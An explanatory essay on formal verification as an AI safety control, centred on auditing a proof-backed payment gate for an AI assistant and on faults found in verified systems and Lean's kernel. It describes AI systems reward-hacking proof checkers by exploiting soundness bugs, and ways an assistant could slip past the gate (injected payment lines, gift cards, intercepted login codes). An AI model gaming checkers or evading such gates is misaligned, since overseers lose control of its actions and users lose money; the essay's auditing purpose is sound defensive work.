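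ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that funding for them is still open. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. The programme ends in late 2027.

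The new direction favours systems that are easier to model. A firewall handles data in published formats, while a supply chain depends on factories, weather and people. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure to model physical systems. Even so, the programme will now provide less evidence about whether its original aim was achievable.

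### The dispute over world models

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about AI will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its software was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed, since a short circuit could have ruined it. Dickson also thinks that a proof about the world would need very detailed data about the world's starting state, and that any guarantees would cover only short periods.

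Ammann replies that a model doesn't need to be exact if its errors are always on the safe side. For example, the car's software can rely on the brakes managing at least 3 m/s² without measuring the exact grip of the road. It can also use a lower limit on the distance to the obstacle instead of a complete description of the starting state. A guarantee that covers only a short time can also be useful if a backup is always available. The decision module in a Simplex car has to check only one cycle ahead, as long as the car can still stop at the end of that cycle.

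These replies work when someone can find a safe limit and the system remains useful within it. They don't resolve Dickson's worry about causes the model leaves out, such as a snapped brake cable, which would make the limit of 3 m/s² as wrong as the limit of 5.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof based on a world model hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

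The gate does move the problem, but the new question may be much easier. The user of the payments assistant now has to ask whether the bank carries out each instruction at most once and for the right amount, rather than how a language model will respond to every possible email. Engineers can test what the bank does, but they still need threat modelling to find routes missing from the model of the system, such as an emailed password reset that could let the assistant log in to the bank.

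The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans before producing it. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson likewise says we shouldn't expect provably safe DNA machines.

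Ammann answers with a narrower claim. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a human, software would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and establish that none could get the virus into a cell. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human ones, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, and each would need a model of only a tiny patch of cell surface. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the wider system of biological defences based on this idea is too hard for current technology.

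This reply shows that the proposal needs far less than a simulation of the whole body, but it also changes what the proof would guarantee. A sequence could carry the instructions for a poison without helping any virus enter a cell. Checking proteins in pairs could also miss viruses that need several proteins to work together, as herpes simplex does. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about "safe for humans", but scientists could at least try to model the claim "cannot enter a human cell".

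The same distinction applies to other prohibitions:

| Prohibition | What the world model has to get right | Can people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than 1,000 euros a day from this account | How the bank carries out instructions, which accounts belong to whom, and who else can pay | Mostly, with the bank's help |
| The car is never moving when it collides with something | The weakest braking and the fastest obstacle | Yes, but conditions can change suddenly |
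| No unapproved person can open a confidential file | Who can open each file, including changes made by others | Yes, if every change passes the gate |
| No unapproved person learns what the folder contains | What people tell each other and work out for themselves | No |
| The user never loses money to fraud | Which invoices are genuine, and whom the user believes | No |

Ammann has the better argument on the first three, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have the better argument on the last two. Ammann largely agrees with them on those two. Ammann's reply rules out chatbots as a promising use because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It also excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles, since they might find routes that no model based on current physics includes.

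Dickson's example of a drone that never harms people involves harms on both sides of this line. Engineers could try to prove that the drone never flies into anyone who moves slower than 10 m/s, using the same kind of reasoning as for the car, but they couldn't prove that nobody will use its camera to find out when a house is empty.

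## How to judge a claim that a system cannot do something

Suppose a company sells the payments assistant with the sentence "the assistant cannot pay any recipient more than 1,000 euros a day" and offers a machine-checked proof as evidence. A customer or an auditor can find out whether the proof supports the sentence in seven steps:

1. Read the theorem itself, because a summary may claim more.
2. Find out what the theorem quantifies over, meaning which requests, accounts and times it covers.
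3. List the trusted base, which is everything that must work but that the proof leaves out.
4. Give the verifier a deliberately unsafe version of the gate and confirm that the proof fails.
5. Look for ways to move money without passing the gate.
6. Confirm that the program now running is the one in the proof.
7. Ask who can change the policy.

Reading comes before testing because no amount of testing can rescue a claim whose theorem is about the wrong thing.

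### Where verified systems have failed

Most of these steps examine the edges of a proof, where researchers have found most of the bugs in verified systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each program had a machine-checked proof. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

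| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | One request could carry several hidden commands |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

A study of three verified programs found 16 bugs. The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers stay consistent, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. The verified programs were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for precise conclusions. But the faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, so an assessor can examine such code closely.

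The hidden commands show how a bug where the proven code exchanges data with other software can defeat a correct proof. One server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, but also accepted them inside a client's data. A payment gate that sent its instructions to the bank as lines of text could have the same flaw. The assistant would request 10 euros, with a payment reference that contained a line break and a second instruction for 5,000. The gate would approve a payment of 10 euros, but the bank would follow both instructions and pay 5,010.

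*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the same pattern in an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent that had not been told about the proofs ran the program 105,823,818 times on generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The other was in the unverified code that reads archive files. There, a 156-byte file that gave its data size as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

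This is good evidence that verified code can be very robust, but some of the robustness comes from Lean's design, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs.

Verified parts can also contain mistakes. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in software used by the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. For example, one specification contained a wrong constant, and a proof that code matches its specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in February, on behalf of libcrux's developers, that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. Kobeissi's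 full list of 13 appeared only in a later revision.

### Reading the theorem

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that if the program compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, it gets the original data back. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. It doesn't cover files built by an attacker, and a file of that kind triggered both bugs. Someone who hears that lean-zip is "verified as correct end to end" might therefore wrongly expect it to handle any file safely.

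A small difference in what a theorem quantifies over can greatly change what it rules out. If the theorem is "for every request, the gate pays at most 1,000 euros", the gate could still pay 1,000 euros into a plumber's account ten times in one day. The theorem "for every sequence of requests, the gate pays each account at most 1,000 euros a day" rules this out.

The assessor should also check whether the theorem is about actions or effects. Moon and Varshney's main theorem is about actions, and only a separate corollary extends it to effects on the outside world, by assuming that every such effect passes through the verified program. Their paper's subtitle, "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", is accurate for the theorem, but a customer who cares about what happens to their money needs the corollary, and therefore evidence that its assumption holds.

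### Listing the trusted base

For each item in the trusted base, the assessor should ask who checked it and how. Part of the list is easy to get because proof checkers can print a proof's *axioms*, the statements it uses without proving them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that users can expect to see. Any other axiom needs an explanation.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why this check is worth a minute. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long. Trail of Bits, a security company, wrote a false one in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed the usual tick marks beside it. The false proof used a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large position, the function returned an empty text according to its definition in Lean, but the compiled version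 returned the whole original. Together, these results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction Lean could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's list of axioms exposed the flaw because it included an extra axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler.

### When an AI system supplies the proof

A proof checker's *kernel* is the part that accepts or rejects each step. In 2026 people also found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Unlike the trick with Fermat's theorem, these exploit faults in the kernel. Anyone who uses one can "prove" that a gate with no checks obeys the payment cap, and the list of axioms may look normal.

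AI systems helped find many of these faults. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the underlying fault also got past Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list another fault that got past Comparator. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

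Lean's developers fixed all of these faults, and published the fix for the one behind the Collatz proof an hour after receiving the report. They point out that the three September faults require deliberately constructed input, which someone honestly trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to produce.

If developers reward an AI system for every proof that the checker accepts, a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a true one, so training may teach the system to look for faults in the checker. It can also try far more variations than a person would. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases and has commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Lean's guidance on validating proofs now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

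The remedy is to check the proof again with software that the proof's author can't influence. With Comparator, the assessor writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves exactly the assessor's statement. This also prevents an AI system from changing the theorem's meaning by redefining a symbol. According to the tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the assessor can add nanoda, an independently written kernel. The check is then sound as long as at least one kernel is correct.

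The Collatz proof passed nanoda too, because it exploited two unrelated faults, one in each kernel. But nanoda's developers had fixed the one in nanoda a week before the fault in Lean's kernel became known, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura concludes that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both checkers up to date.

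Checkers also have to be different enough not to share faults. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of the September faults. Lean's developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, did not have that fault. But it did have the one behind the Collatz proof, because its programmers had copied the design of that part from the official kernel.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares more than 30 proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel and another checker, nanoda, rejected all 97. That is reassuring about known tricks, but the collection would not include a new one.

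The assessor can check the central proof for the payment cap by hand, because it is only a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody could do that for the xv6 kernel's proof, which is 1.6 million lines long.

### Trying an unsafe version

A valid proof establishes no limit if the rule forbids nothing, as with the vacuous specification that Moon and Varshney's tool produced. To test for this, the assessor deliberately introduces an error into the gate and runs the verifier again. If the gate checks *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000, where *t* is today's total and *a* is the new amount, the assessor could change the check to *a* ≤ 1,000. The proof should then fail, and if it still passes, the theorem does not describe a daily cap.

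Fonseca and colleagues used this method on IronFleet, one of the three systems they studied. IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness had never included the feature, but they added a note to the specification to make that clear.

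The payments assistant needs the same test, because a repeated instruction can make the bank pay twice. The assessor should also try a gate that sends every approved instruction twice. Other useful variants accept negative amounts or lose the day's total after a restart.

Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that generates such variants by disabling pieces of code at random, and reports any that still pass the verifier. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the repeated-request problem when they pointed it at one function, 377 at another and 8,015 at a third. Each attempt requires another run of the verifier, so the assessor should choose the most important functions by hand.

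The verifier itself should get a similar test, using a plainly false statement. IronFleet's build tool would have failed this test because it stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that gave the number of errors. It missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. The tool therefore declared any program correct, even one that asserted a contradiction, and would have passed every unsafe variant as well.

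These tests show only that the rule forbids the particular things the assessor tried. An unsafe version that nobody thought of may still pass.

### Looking for effects outside the gate

The developer should already have a list of the assistant's possible routes to the outside world, and the assessor should compile a second list without looking at the first. For payments, the bank is a good place to start because it can list every login, card, standing order and connected app that can take money from the account, including any the developer has forgotten.

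A simple experiment can then test the list. With the user's permission, the assessor switches off the gate's access to the bank and tells the assistant to pay someone one euro by any means it can find. If the euro arrives, there is another route. If it doesn't, the assistant may have missed one, so the experiment can disprove the claim but not prove it. Proofs about the underlying operating system help to close routes, but the assessor has to remember what they exclude, such as faulty hardware.

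A company's own list of exclusions is a good sign, and it gives an assessor a place to start. Wu and colleagues, for example, say that money might move without their gate's permission, and that their design does not establish that the evidence behind a decision is true or that the transfer has the right result.

### Confirming that the running program is the proved one

A developer may verify one version of a gate and install another. The assessor can have the verified source code rebuilt and compare the hash of the resulting program with the hash of the one that is running. If the gate runs on someone else's computer, remote attestation can supply the running program's hash.

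Even when the hashes match, a proof about a translation of the source code may not hold for the source code itself. The tool hax, for example, translates Rust programs into F*, a language for proofs, in 35 stages. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of difference between the original code and what the proof covers. In one, the translation distorts details that matter for security.

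Random tests can reveal gaps between a specification and the running program by comparing their answers. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), the 188th random test of a permission system for agents found a command that the specification allowed but the running system refused. One part of the software called the necessary permission "compute.exec", and another part had no permission by that name. Each part worked correctly in isolation, so separate tests of the two had missed the problem.

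That mismatch only blocked a legitimate command, but a similar one could let a forbidden payment through. The assessor could connect the payments assistant's installed gate to a test account, send it thousands of random sequences of requests, and compare every decision with the formal rule. The sequences should include requests that arrive together and restarts in the middle of a payment, because the proof may treat each request as a single uninterrupted step.

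### Asking who can change the policy

A cap of 1,000 euros gives little protection if the assistant, or anyone who can fool the user, can raise it. The assessor should get the names of everyone who can edit the policy, restart the gate with different settings or approve a new version.

Wu and colleagues limit this power by requiring a payment to satisfy both a *root policy* and an *operational policy*. Changes to the operational policy can add requirements but never remove those of the root policy. The user could put the 1,000-euro cap in the root policy and let the company's staff add temporary restrictions, such as a lower cap during a suspected fraud. Any change to the policy, the amount or the recipient also cancels earlier approvals, so an approval for 100 euros can't be reused for 900. They also tested what happens when someone revokes a permission at the moment the agent uses it. All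 100 trials ended in a permitted state, with the permission either used or revoked.

The specification needs the same protection as the policy. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes how a team whose proof fails shortly before a release may be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof passes, instead of fixing the code. This is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. For example, if someone added "except for recurring payments" to the cap, the proof would pass, but the assistant could get around the cap by labelling every payment as recurring. The paper recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. An assessor should therefore ask for the specification's full history and the reason for each exception.

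### Auditing one sentence

The company's sentence was "the assistant cannot pay any recipient more than 1,000 euros a day". Suppose its theorem is that for every sequence of requests, every account number and every date on the gate's clock, the gate's instructions to the bank add up to at most 1,000 euros. The sentence follows from the theorem only with several assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | How a failure would show |
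|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid, and the rule forbids overspending | Two up-to-date checkers accept the proof, and unsafe versions of the gate fail | A newer checker rejects the proof, or an unsafe version passes |
| The running gate and its policy are the proved ones | Matching hashes, and random tests against the formal rule | The hashes differ, or a decision contradicts the rule |
| There is one running total, which survives restarts and simultaneous requests | A design with a single locked total, and tests that interrupt payments | The bank statement exceeds the cap although the gate's record does not |
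| Every payment passes the gate | The bank's list of everything with access to the account, and attempts to pay by other routes | A payment on the statement has no entry in the gate's record |
| The bank carries out each instruction at most once and for the right amount | The bank's written terms, and a test that sends one instruction twice | One payment number appears twice, or an amount differs |
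| The gate and the bank agree on when a day begins | Clock and time-zone settings, and test payments around midnight | The statement shows more than 1,000 euros on one date |
| Each recipient has only one account | Usually none | Probably not at all, unless the user recognises both accounts |
| Only the user can raise the cap | A login that the assistant can't use, and a record of changes | The record contains a change the user didn't make |

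The company can support most of these assumptions, but not the one about accounts. The plumber may well have two, so the words "any recipient" claim too much. "The assistant cannot pay" also goes too far, because a search for other routes can find one that is open but can't prove that none exists. This sentence claims only what the company has shown, if the evidence about the gate is in order:

"Whatever the AI model requests, version 3.2 of our gate never instructs the bank to pay more than 1,000 euros to one account number on one date."

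The company could add that it tried to make the assistant pay by other routes and failed, and that the bank has agreed to carry out each instruction only once. These belong in separate sentences because the first is a test result and the second is a third party's promise. The corrected version is less attractive as advertising, but it lets customers see the remaining gaps. For instance, a customer who reads "one account number" has reason to ask what happens when the assistant pays five accounts.

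### What a change does to the claim

The corrected sentence names a version because a proof about version 3.2 does not cover version 3.3. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" and describes how libcrux's developers rerun the verification on every proposed change before accepting it. They must also state how much of each addition they have verified. The payments company should do the same, and compare the hashes again after every installation.

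Different changes affect different assumptions, so the assessor rarely has to start again from the beginning:

- **An update to the gate** requires a new run of the proof and the unsafe variants. The bank's terms are unaffected.
- **An update to the AI model** leaves the proof intact, but the assessor should repeat the search for routes, in case the new model finds one that the old model missed.
- **A new tool** can break the claim without touching the gate. If the company adds a tool that buys gift cards with a stored credit card, the theorem is still true, and the assistant can send the plumber 3,000 euros in gift cards.
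- **A new permission** can do the same. Access to the user's text messages might give the assistant the codes that the bank sends to confirm a login. Access to a second bank account, behind a second gate with its own total, would double the amount the plumber could receive.

New tools and permissions are the easiest changes to overlook, because every proof still passes after they are added. The company should therefore link its claim to a list of the assistant's tools and permissions. When the list changes, it should automatically suspend the claim until someone has checked the new entry.

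A fault in the proof checker also casts doubt on the claim. Brossard recommends rechecking existing security proofs with a corrected checker, and notes that this could matter for official certification. The Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use to certify security products, call for formal verification at their highest levels, and the aviation software standard DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods. If a manufacturer used a faulty version of Lean to produce evidence for certification, that evidence would be in doubt until someone rechecked the proofs.
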